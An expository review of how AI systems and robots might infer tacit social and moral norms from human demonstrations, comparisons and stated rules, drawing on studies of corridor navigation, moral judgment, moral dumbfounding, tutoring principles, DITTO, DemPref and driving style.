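# Inferring Tacit Human Norms from Demonstrations

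## Tacit norms and the idea of learning from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations means working out how to act from a record of what people do, rather than from their instructions. Robotics researchers use it for skills that are tedious to program, but it also offers a way to learn norms, which are shared standards about how one should or should not act in a kind of situation. People follow many tacit norms, which they cannot adequately state when asked, so asking people what they want tends to miss them. This is a practical worry when people delegate tasks to AI systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms help make it tolerably safe to hand a task to a person, and that AI systems act without that restraint.

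Suppose a robot has to reach a door at the far end of an office corridor, and two people stand in the middle, facing each other and talking. The straight route runs between them and is 10 metres long, while the route behind one of them, along the wall, is 12 metres. People in this position usually take the longer route. But if asked how a robot should behave in an office, most would probably talk about not bumping into anyone, and few would mention not passing between people who are talking.

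Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, simulated a robot in nearly this situation. Their standard planner added up distance and the cost of obstacles, and sent the robot straight between people who were talking because the gap held no obstacle. When they added a term for social cost, the robot went around. They trained that term on 500,000 artificial maps in which their own software had already filled the gap between the talkers with a virtual obstacle. The researchers knew the rule and wrote it in, which works well for a norm somebody has thought of.

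Training a model on recorded human behaviour does not guarantee that it learns the norm either. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot try to pass two people who were walking and talking. They tested several systems, including ViNT, a navigation model whose training data included demonstrations of considerate robot driving. ViNT often headed straight for its goal, and it spent an average of 1.4 seconds in the space between the two people. There were only three trials, and the training data may have held few cases like this one.

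### What people do and what they approve of

Norms in this sense include more than moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) also counts rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk, which can have their effect without being written down. A person who has adopted a norm uses it to guide her own behavior and to judge other people's. Someone who cannot state a tacit norm may therefore still wince when another person breaks it.

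An engineer also cannot build in a fixed list of norms, because norms vary between societies. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) gives the example of marriage between first cousins, which is absolutely forbidden in parts of Korea but permitted in Saudi Arabia. People must therefore learn much of what they know about norms from those around them, and children learn a good deal of it without deliberate teaching.

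The word "norm" has two meanings that a learner must keep apart. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The distinction comes from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), whose first experiment shows why it matters here. The researchers put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. When they had covered the floor with litter beforehand, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when drivers had just seen someone else drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor.

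Disapproval of littering was presumably much the same on both floors. A machine that learned only from the dirty garage would conclude that dropping paper is fairly normal, and as a description of that garage it would be right. The basic effect seems to hold up: FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering. (The replication disagreed with the original on a detail. A single piece of litter could lead people to drop more, where Cialdini and his co-authors had expected it to make them drop less.)

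People also have personal norms, which *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) defines as their internal standards of right and wrong in a given situation. Someone asked what is right may be reporting this private standard, which may differ from what the group approves of.

In the corridor, the descriptive norm is that most people go around two people talking, and the injunctive norm is that people think it rude to walk between them. Neither norm is absolute. *Territorial influences on the permeability of group spatial boundaries* (Schiavo, Kobashi et al., 1995) reports an experiment in which 186 women students came upon two women talking in a corridor. Significantly more students walked between the pair in a dormitory than in a classroom building, and the difference was larger when obstacles blocked part of the way. The paper attributes the difference between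 buildings to students feeling more ownership of a dormitory. The norm depends on the place and the available space, but few people would probably mention those conditions if asked to state it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea of tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi observes that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. Similarly, we recognise a friend at a glance, even though any description we give would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time got round this problem by asking witnesses to choose from slides of 550 facial characteristics, which is much easier than describing a face.

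Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the details to attend to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on her muscles, and if she turned her full attention to her muscles, she would wobble. Polanyi was writing about skill and perception. Extending his idea to norms is a further step, because a norm also involves other people's approval, but it seems reasonable. A person walking down a corridor attends to the door and makes small adjustments around other people without thinking about how.

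A norm can go unstated for different reasons, though, and it is worth knowing which one applies.

Some norms are too obvious to mention. The speaker assumes that any listener already knows them, or never thinks of the situations where they apply. The bare corridor rule is probably one of these, since Eirale and his co-authors had no trouble putting it in a sentence. A speaker who sees a picture of a robot pushing through a conversation will state the rule at once. Strictly speaking, such a norm is not tacit, because people can state it when asked the right question.

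Other norms are hard to verbalise. In Polanyi's example, a skier is intensely aware of controlling her whole body but cannot name the principles that keep her upright. The details of the corridor norm are similarly hard to state. How far apart two people in conversation must stand before it is acceptable to walk between them depends on how wide the corridor is, how absorbed they look and how fast one is walking, and each of these factors changes how much the others matter. Expert systems were programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks this kind of mutual dependence explains why they succeeded in narrow fields but fell short as a general approach. This is one author's reading, and the labour of maintaining thousands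 of rules is another plausible cause.

Sometimes people are not conscious of what guides them. Polanyi describes experiments in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. In others, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. This is the hardest case for anyone who relies on asking, because people may sincerely give a false answer, and the listener cannot tell from the answer that it is false.

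Philosophers have not accepted all of this. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, raises a puzzle: if nobody can say what is known, it is unclear whether anything is known, and if somebody can say it, it is no longer tacit. He also doubts Polanyi's general claim that recognition always rests on details we are not attending to. A favourite example in this literature is sexing day-old chicks, which trainees learn to do with 95% accuracy after four to six weeks. Thornton notes that they often learned with diagrams and later outgrew them, so they may well once have been able to explain how they did it and lost the habit. He proposes that tacit knowledge is practical, and that people can articulate it by demonstrating it in a particular setting, but not in words alone. If he is right, demonstration is the natural way to express such knowledge and not just an inferior substitute for stating it.

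### Situations, policies and rewards

In the corridor example, the situation consists of the positions of the talkers, the walker and the door, and the actions are the two routes. Each step could count as a separate action, but two routes are enough to calculate with. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions from which a learner infers how to act, and the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour it records. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Go round nine times in ten" and "always take the shortest way" are both policies.

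A feature is a measured property of a situation or action on which its desirability may depend. Two features are enough for the corridor: the length of the route in metres, and crossing, which is 1 if the route runs through the space between the talkers and 0 if it does not. That space is called the o-space. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) describes how people in conversation arrange themselves around this empty area, to which they have equal, direct and exclusive access.

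A reward function scores situations and actions by how desirable they are. A simple one for the corridor is

reward = −(length) − w × (crossing)

where the weight w is the number of extra metres one would walk to avoid an intrusion. Going between the talkers scores −10 − w, and going round scores −12. If w is 0, the robot goes between them. If w is 5, the scores are −15 and −12 and it goes round. The choice flips at w = 2. The numbers are invented, but the form is close to what engineers use: the planner of Eirale and colleagues adds distance, obstacles and social cost in the same way and looks for the lowest total. The survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) takes a stricter line and treats a standing conversation group as a space the robot may not enter at all, which amounts to an infinite w. Some of the students in the dormitory evidently had a finite one.

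Imitation learning covers methods that learn how to act from demonstrations, and two kinds matter most here. Behaviour cloning predicts the demonstrator's action directly from the situation. In the corridor, it would learn that people who come upon two talkers steer towards the wall, but it would not learn why.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. In the corridor, it would search for values of w that make going round the better choice. A robot could then plan with one of those values in a lobby where nobody had recorded a path.

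Researchers have applied both to walking. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a widely used way to capture how pedestrians navigate, but cautions that the norms for a robot in a home differ substantially from those in a hospital.

### Why behaviour does not speak for itself

A walker who goes round the talkers may be following the norm, but she may also want to read a noticeboard on the far wall, be pushing a trolley too wide for the gap, or always keep to the left. Somebody who cuts between the talkers may have been looking at his phone, or he may accept the norm and break it anyway. Behaviour reflects goals, ability, habit and error as well as norms, and the recorded path can look the same whichever of them produced it.

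The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses toothbrushing to distinguish shared habits from social norms. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so it is only a shared habit. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. A camera does not record these expectations, so someone who sees only the behavior could mistake a habit for a norm. An observer could also miss a norm that exists. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm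 was the reason they hunted alone.

More data helps less than one might hope. Thornton retells Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to add 2, gets everything right up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Every number up to 1000 fitted both his rule and the teacher's. Similarly, a hundred demonstrations of walking round two people who are talking fit the rule "do not cross between people who are talking", but they also fit "stay a metre away from everybody" and "walk along the wall". These rules require different behaviour only in other situations, such as when two strangers wait in silence on opposite sides of the corridor.

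So a learner has to make assumptions about how people choose. Suppose people always take the route with the higher reward. Then one trip round shows only that w is at least 2, and if the same person also walks between the talkers once, almost no value of w fits both trips. Suppose instead that people usually take the better route but sometimes slip. Then nine trips round and one between can be explained, but the value of w they imply depends on how careful the learner assumes people are. If people choose carefully, a slip one time in ten means the two routes were nearly equal in reward, so w is only a little above 2. If they are careless, w must be much larger to keep them going round so often, so the same record implies a stronger norm.

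The first step is therefore to test whether people can state the norm, because asking takes less effort than watching, and a norm that people can state may need no demonstrations. If they cannot state it, researchers choose another source of evidence, which may be a different kind of question, comparisons between cases, or behaviour. They then decide whose conduct to record and in what setting, record it, and infer the norm under stated assumptions about how those people choose. Finally, they check the inferred norm on situations outside the record, such as the two silent strangers, where the competing rules give different answers.

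## Testing whether people can state the norm

People can be sincerely wrong about what guides them, so researchers need a separate record of a person's judgments to compare with the norm she states. They usually get this record by having her judge pairs of cases.

For the corridor, one could make two short films. In both, a robot drives between two people standing two metres apart. The people are talking in one film and waiting in silence in the other. The test then has four steps.

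1. Write pairs of cases that differ in a single factor, which here is whether the two people are talking.
2. Have people judge each case separately, and check that their judgments shift with the factor. If they do not, there is no sign of a norm about it and nothing to explain.
3. Show each person whose judgments differed both cases side by side, remind her of her answers, and ask her to justify the difference.
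4. Code whether her justification would produce her own answers. "Because they were talking" would. "Robots should keep their distance" would not, because the distance was the same in both films.

Researchers should collect people's judgments before asking them about the norm, because thinking about reasons can change those judgments. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms.

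### Three rules about harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, ran this test on three rules. The action rule is that causing harm is worse than letting the same harm happen. The contact rule is that harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it. The means rule is that harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm only foreseen as a side effect.

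The means rule is the hardest to grasp without an example. Suppose a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and pulling a lever will save them but kill one man. In one version, his death is a means of saving the five, because the lever drops him off a footbridge into the boxcar's path and his body slows it down. In the other, his death is a side effect, because the lever sends the boxcar down a side track and also happens to drop him onto that track.

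Volunteers on a website rated 30 such scenarios, plus two controls, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, six for each rule. Among the 332 people analyzed, average ratings shifted in the predicted direction on every pair, with statistically significant shifts on 17. The researchers then asked each person to justify their ratings on up to five pairs where those ratings had followed the rule. They discarded 65 answers that were nonsensical or showed a misunderstanding, leaving 526 to code.

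The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the two cases that could account for the person's ratings. In 95% of sufficient answers, this was the difference the researchers had in mind, though it did not have to be. An answer could belong to more than one category.

| Justification | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
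|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Added facts or claimed a mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could state the action rule, and fewer than a third could state the means rule. People often realized that the contact rule had influenced their judgments, then rejected it. One wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". A machine trained only on the ratings would learn the contact rule, even from people who reject it when they see it written down. The test can reveal this conflict between people's ratings and their stated views, but not which of the two the machine should follow.

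The last row of the table includes answers from people who said they had clicked the wrong button, or had assumed that the victim would survive when the text said he would not. These answers could be true, but honest mistakes should be equally common whichever rule a pair was testing. Such answers followed 9% of all the means pairs that people judged and 9% of the contact pairs, but only 5% of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some of them were confabulations, explanations that people invent when they cannot find the real one. This seems right, but if 5% is roughly the rate of honest mistakes, more than half of these answers on means pairs may have been true.

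The coding is fairly reliable. Two coders, one of them an author of the paper, agreed on whether the justification was sufficient in 89% of answers. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77, and researchers usually call anything above 0.75 excellent. They agreed equally often on whether someone had given a principle that did not fit, but kappa was only 0.32 because few answers fell into that category, so two coders would agree most of the time by chance. The 16% in the table is therefore uncertain.

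A more serious worry is that some people had no rule to report. On four of the six means pairs, the average rating moved by 0.3 points or less on the seven-point scale, so some people's ratings may have fit the rule by accident. The researchers repeated the analysis allowing for the size of the shift in each pair, and the differences between the rules remained. This is reassuring, though 18 pairs are not many for such a check.

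A sufficient answer also does not prove that the person had the rule in mind when she made her judgment. She may have worked it out afterwards from the two texts in front of her, so the authors think their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. This matters much less to somebody who wants to write the norm down, and who only needs people to produce a rule that fits their judgments. People do not have to defend the rule either. A person can state that acting is worse than failing to act without knowing why.

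### How strong is the evidence on the means rule?

The idea behind the means rule, which philosophers call the principle of double effect, is the best-known candidate for a moral rule that people follow but cannot state. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested it in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, with about 5,000 visitors to the same website. 89% said it was permissible for a passenger to turn a runaway train onto a side track, killing one person instead of five, but only 11% said it was permissible for a man to shove someone off a footbridge to stop the train. The researchers asked 597 people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why, and set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions. Only 30% of the remaining 330 gave a sufficient justification, even though naming any factual difference between the cases was enough. Counting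 the excluded answers as failures lowers the figure to about 17%. People who had read moral philosophy did somewhat better, with 41% giving a sufficient answer compared with 27% of the others.

But the two train cases differ in several ways. Shoving involves touching the victim, and it endangers someone who was safe before. So the researchers wrote a more closely matched pair in which a bystander throws the same switch in both cases. In one, a man's body on the side track stops the train, and in the other, a heavy object behind him does. The gap was much smaller, with 56% calling the action permissible when the man's body was the means and 72% when his death was a side effect.

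Only 5.8% of people who saw both of these cases in one session judged them differently, probably because the texts looked alike. The researchers therefore went back to people who had seen only one of the cases, on average 20 weeks later, and showed them the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 now gave conflicting judgments. After strict exclusions, 23 justifications were left, of which three were sufficient. The sample is very small, and the reported confidence interval for this proportion runs from 2% to 34%. For anyone writing pairs, the practical lesson is to separate closely matched cases in time or give them to different people.

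Later work confirms the large gap but casts doubt on the small one. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the side-track and footbridge cases with 6,842 people. They found that 71% approved in the first case and 17% in the second, an effect about half the original size. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. They found a small overall difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, and its size depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact. They also list two studies in which the tightly matched pair produced no gap. In one, 89% approved of both actions, and in the other, 77% did.

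So the means rule probably influences people's judgments, but only weakly when nobody touches the victim. That makes it a poor model for the tacit norms a robot most needs to learn, which are the ones people would strongly object to seeing violated. People can't be expected to explain such a small difference in their judgments, so the second step of the test is worth repeating with new people before anyone draws conclusions from the justifications.

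There may not be a separate moral rule here. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between means and side effects changes moral judgments mainly by changing how intentional the harm seems, and that the difference between action and omission does so mainly by changing who seems to have caused it. People might therefore be applying a rule that anybody can state, such as "do not harm people on purpose", without being able to state how they decide what was on purpose. Something similar could be true in the corridor, where everyone can say "don't interrupt" but it is much harder to say what counts as interrupting. A machine would then need to learn what people count as interrupting, and giving it more rules would not help much.

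### People who run out of reasons

Psychologists have a related idea called moral dumbfounding, which means sticking to a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it. The standard evidence is an unpublished study from 2000 in which Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors interviewed 31 American undergraduates. In its most famous story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They keep it secret, and it makes them feel closer. When students objected, the interviewer pointed out that nobody had been harmed. Many students ran out of arguments and said they just knew it was wrong. The share who approved rose only from 20% at the start to 32% by the end.

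Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, object that these students did have reasons, because they never believed the story. Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

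They then held a similar interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. Nobody who heard the counterargument changed their mind, but the average number of reasons the disapprovers gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of them said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet all 21 still believed that the siblings' act would have bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out this contradiction to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought the rules of the exercise required them to assume no harm.

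In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues applied a stricter definition. A student could count as dumbfounded only if she believed both that the act did no harm and that breaking a norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had disapproved of the act. After interviews about the inconsistency, one of the four still counted as dumbfounded.

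McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. In their example, a man turns down a swim because drying off afterwards is too much trouble. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, he says "exactly", although the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. They also point out that the interviews that reduced the count from four students to one pressured the students to look consistent.

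The researchers therefore asked people to give reasons in their own words right after the story. They excluded only people who both wrote down a reason about harm or breaking a norm and endorsed it when asked directly. Of 110 people, 14 were eligible under the older criteria, and none of them said that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Under the new criteria, 52 were eligible and eight said this. In a larger study of 502 people, the researchers attributed a judgment to harm only if the person also applied the same principle elsewhere, for example to boxing and rugby. They counted 69 of the 345 eligible people as dumbfounded.

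Their best evidence comes from the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. In the larger study, 66 of these 125 people had still endorsed a belief that was supposed to explain why others condemned it, so endorsing a belief is a poor guide to what motivates people's judgments. The boxing and rugby condition is less convincing, since a person can reasonably think that incest damages a family in a way that a rugby injury does not. Only one of the 111 people in one study passed it, which suggests that it was too strict.

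The effect does not seem to be confined to Western students. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for it in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. The teaching page *Moral Dumbfounding* reports that they found it in all three, although the story that produced it most often varied by region. The page also says that Royzman and colleagues never compared harmless stories with harmful ones, the key contrast in the original study.

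Some people probably are dumbfounded, but far fewer than the first interviews suggested. The dispute has limited bearing on tacit norms, because the norm against incest is not tacit. People can state it instantly but lack a justification for it. Cushman and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish their test from Haidt's.

The dispute is more useful as a warning about how to ask. Arguing with people can make them look as if they have nothing to say, and giving them a list of reasons can make them look better informed than they are. It helps to check whether people accept the case as described, let them answer in their own words before offering any others, and give them time. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) found that partly occupying people's attention can make them give fewer reasons. A norm could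 therefore seem tacit simply because the respondents were distracted.

### Sorting a norm

A norm is statable if people give it in answer to an open question and their answer predicts how they judge new cases. The prediction is required because a person can state a rule fluently but judge by something else.

A norm is statable with better questions if people miss it at first but can state it after seeing a matched pair or talking through a case with a patient interviewer. Researchers who study skilled work use a structured interview called cognitive task analysis, in which the interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what she does, looks for and decides at each point. Showing people a list of candidate rules may also help, but Hauser and colleagues doubt that picking from a list shows real access to a rule, because people might just be looking for a principle that fits the judgment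 they have already made. That objection is fair if the question is how people reason, but if the aim is to get the norm right, testing the rules' predictions on new cases will expose most of those that fit only the judgments already made.

The remaining norms are tacit. People's judgments shift reliably with some factor, and the shift replicates with different people and cases, but their justifications don't account for it. There is no agreed cut-off between tacit and statable norms. A rule at 81% is plainly statable and one at 32% mostly isn't, but the contact rule, at 60%, could be classified either way.

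Whether most people can state a rule may not matter much, because someone else may be able to. Even for the means rule, about a third of the justifications were sufficient. A researcher can take the rule from the people who state it and check whether it predicts the judgments of those who do not. If it does, she can write the rule down instead of recording behaviour.

People may be able to name the features of the reward function without knowing their weights. Asked why the robot may drive between one pair of people and not another, somebody might answer "because they were further apart". That would count as a sufficient justification, but a robot also needs to know how far apart people must be, and how that distance changes in a narrow corridor. One way to test whether people know this is to ask them at what distance they would start to object, then show them films in which the gap widens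 step by step and see where their judgments change. If the two distances differ, people can state the norm only in outline, and the details have to come from comparisons or behaviour.

People who fail every version of the test can still provide evidence about the norm. Those who could not explain the means rule had rated the scenarios one by one, and their ratings revealed the rule. Similarly, an office worker may be unable to say in advance what would make a robot rude, yet object as soon as she sees it squeeze past her. She can therefore help check a norm that someone else has inferred.

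## Choosing between asking, comparing and watching

When people can state a norm only in outline, or not at all, a researcher can still ask them for rules and accept some gaps, show them two examples and ask which is better, or record what they do. Stating a rule requires putting it into words, while choosing between two examples only requires recognising the better one. To demonstrate a norm, people must be able to do the task and must do it the way they would want it done.

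Methods also differ in how much a single observation tells the researcher. Suppose she knows only that w, the extra metres worth walking to avoid an intrusion in the corridor, lies between 0 and 16. She shows someone a film of a robot cutting between the talkers and another of it taking an 8-metre detour. The viewer's preference rules out half the range, and four reliable answers narrow w down to within a metre. But if w also depends on the width of the corridor and how absorbed the talkers look, she needs many more pairs of films, and she has to think of those factors before she can film them. One recorded walk shows where the walker began to turn, how close they passed and whether they slowed down, but it is harder to interpret because habit and hurry also affect the path.

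A stated rule covers places where nobody has recorded anything, but it tends to lack exceptions. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that organisations write down what to do in the normal case and leave out the occasions when doing so went wrong. In their example, a policy requires staff to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution, but some customers just want to know the size of their refund, and repeated empathy makes them angrier. Li and Zhao suggest asking for a concrete case in which the rule failed and looking for the one factor that made the difference. They have not tested this, but it resembles the paired-case test and takes only an extra question or two.

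| | Carries well | Costs | Requires of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The normal case, including in places nobody has recorded | Little time, but exceptions go missing | Words for what guides her |
| Comparison | Trade-offs between factors the researcher already knows about | Many answers, and the work of making the examples | Recognising the better example |
| Demonstration | Fine detail, and factors nobody thought to ask about | Recording, then separating the norm from goals and habits | The skill to act as she would want others to act |

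### Experts' own principles and principles inferred from their behaviour

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of written principles for replying to a pupil's mistake in maths. Earlier researchers had produced the first set by interviewing four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensing their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and choose the intention behind it from another list.

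The second set came from behaviour. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, 320 real tutoring conversations that ended in a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply. They asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking probing questions.

The researchers then had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes with either set of principles in its prompt. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Replies based on the experts' principles scored 0.470 points higher than replies with no guidance. Replies based on the inferred principles scored 0.716 points higher than replies with no guidance, so inferring principles led to scores 0.246 points higher than asking experts for them.

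In a second study, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes. The scores this time covered only usefulness and caring. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points lower than experts replying to the same mistakes. Novices given the experts' principles scored 0.43 points lower, and those given the inferred principles scored about the same as the experts. Each of these differences could be off by about 0.7 points in either direction, so the study does not establish that the novices matched the experts. The evidence is stronger that the inferred principles helped more than the experts' principles did (a difference of 0.52 points, p < 0.01).

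It is much less clear that the inferred principles contained anything tacit. When GPT-4o wrote principles without seeing any conversations, the resulting replies scored about as well as those based on the experts' principles. The researchers also repeated the first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The principles inferred from conversations again beat the experts' principles, but they did not do significantly better than principles the same models wrote without any conversations. Tutoring advice is easy to find online, and a capable model has presumably trained on plenty of it. General tips from two college websites matched GPT-4o's inferred principles on the overall score, although they did worse on usefulness.

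The format of the principles may explain much of the remaining advantage. In the experts' version, encouraging the student is one item on a long list that doesn't specify when to use it. In the inferred version, the tutor begins by acknowledging the student's effort, which is easy for a novice to do. The inferred version's advantage was clearest on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. When the researchers made GPT-4o fit its inferred principles into three steps, these no longer did significantly better than the experts' principles, and the novices' shortfall was 0.46.

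The scores are also an odd measure of what experts know. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies. Their overall ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71), but their ranking on usefulness agreed less well (0.54). GPT-4o's replies with the inferred principles also scored almost 0.7 points higher than the experts' own replies, whereas one would expect similar scores if the principles had simply captured what experts do. The principles helped people and models write replies that a model rated highly. This is useful for training tutors, but it does not show whether the principles predict what an expert would do or approve of.

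I would still expect recordings to add something to a handful of interviews in many fields, especially ones with less published advice than teaching.

### Examples and written instructions

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, compared demonstrations with instructions people wrote themselves. Their 16 participants, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models, each named four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They supplied two finished emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and often changed nearly half of it. They also wrote and refined their own prompts.

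The researchers trained a model on each person's four emails with a method called DITTO, which works as follows.

1. Train the model briefly on the person's emails.
2. Have the model write several emails for the same tasks.
3. Form pairs in which the person's email counts as better than the model's. In a tenth of the pairs, an email from a later version of the model counts as better than one from an earlier version.
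4. Train the model to make the better email in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, then return to step 2.

DITTO turns four demonstrations into a large set of comparisons by assuming that the person prefers her own writing to the model's, so she never has to compare anything herself.

Participants then judged emails for their other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons against the other methods, while the participants' own prompts won 46.9%. DITTO used Mistral 7B, while the prompts were given to GPT-4, a much larger model.

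Part of this gap comes from training the model, which prompting does not involve. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4 given the participant's prompt and GPT-4 given the same four emails as examples. The emails won 51.6% of their comparisons, which works out to 66 out of 128, against 60 for the prompts. With 16 people, that is hardly a difference. The demonstrations clearly beat the prompts only when the researchers also trained a model on them.

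Shaikh and colleagues also tried to estimate how many comparisons it takes to match four demonstrations. One author chose between 500 pairs of emails from the original model, and training on those choices did not match DITTO. Matching it took more than 500 pairs even when they came from a model already trained on the demonstrations. If neither email sounds like the person, we learn little about what she wants from her choice of the less bad one. This test involved only one person, though, and the number of comparisons needed probably depends on how much they have to determine.

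A later experiment, in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), needed far fewer comparisons. It personalised a model by merging existing ones, so the comparisons mainly had to determine the mixture. One annotator, also an author, made 100 comparisons of image captions while following a "picture book" description and 89 while following a "magazine editor" description. On new images, the annotator preferred the model fitted to the description in use over the other model 89 times out of 100 for one description and 93 for the other. The annotator was following assigned tastes, and someone acting on a tacit preference may choose less consistently.

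### Using demonstrations and comparisons together

Demonstrations can quickly show roughly what a person wants, and comparisons can then correct the details. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, a method based on this idea. Like the corridor example, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A demonstration makes some weights more plausible than others. The method then asks the person to compare pairs of robot movements, chosen so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In the corridor, one walk round the talkers suggests that w is above 2, so asking about half-metre detours would add little.

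In three simulated tasks, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons did as well as roughly 20 to 35 comparisons alone. Extra demonstrations did not always help. On a reaching task with a robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated person would do about equally well with both. The participants judged the robot trained with DemPref better at the task and preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for each).

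Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which gave IRL poor demonstrations to work from. IRL also often put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block stood closer to the robot in the test, the arm sometimes did not try to reach the target. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training layouts and better features would fix this.

On average, participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use than IRL, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each comparison to be generated. The study with real people also had no group that used comparisons alone, so it cannot show how much the demonstration contributed. The researchers had told participants what the robot should do, so the study tested how well they could convey a known goal through an awkward control. Comparisons might add less for behavior that is much easier to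 demonstrate, such as walking down a corridor.

### Whether people want what they do

Comparisons can be worth adding even when demonstrating is easy, because people may not want others to act as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive through traffic in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so students would not recognise their own driving.

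The students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but most thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs. Their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. One student said that a car had left more room than the student would have, when the car was replaying that student's own driving.

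A car that copied these students would therefore have driven too aggressively for many of them. Asking them would not have been straightforward either, because a student who said "drive like me" would have meant a different style from the one recorded. The students had to ride in each car to find out which they liked.

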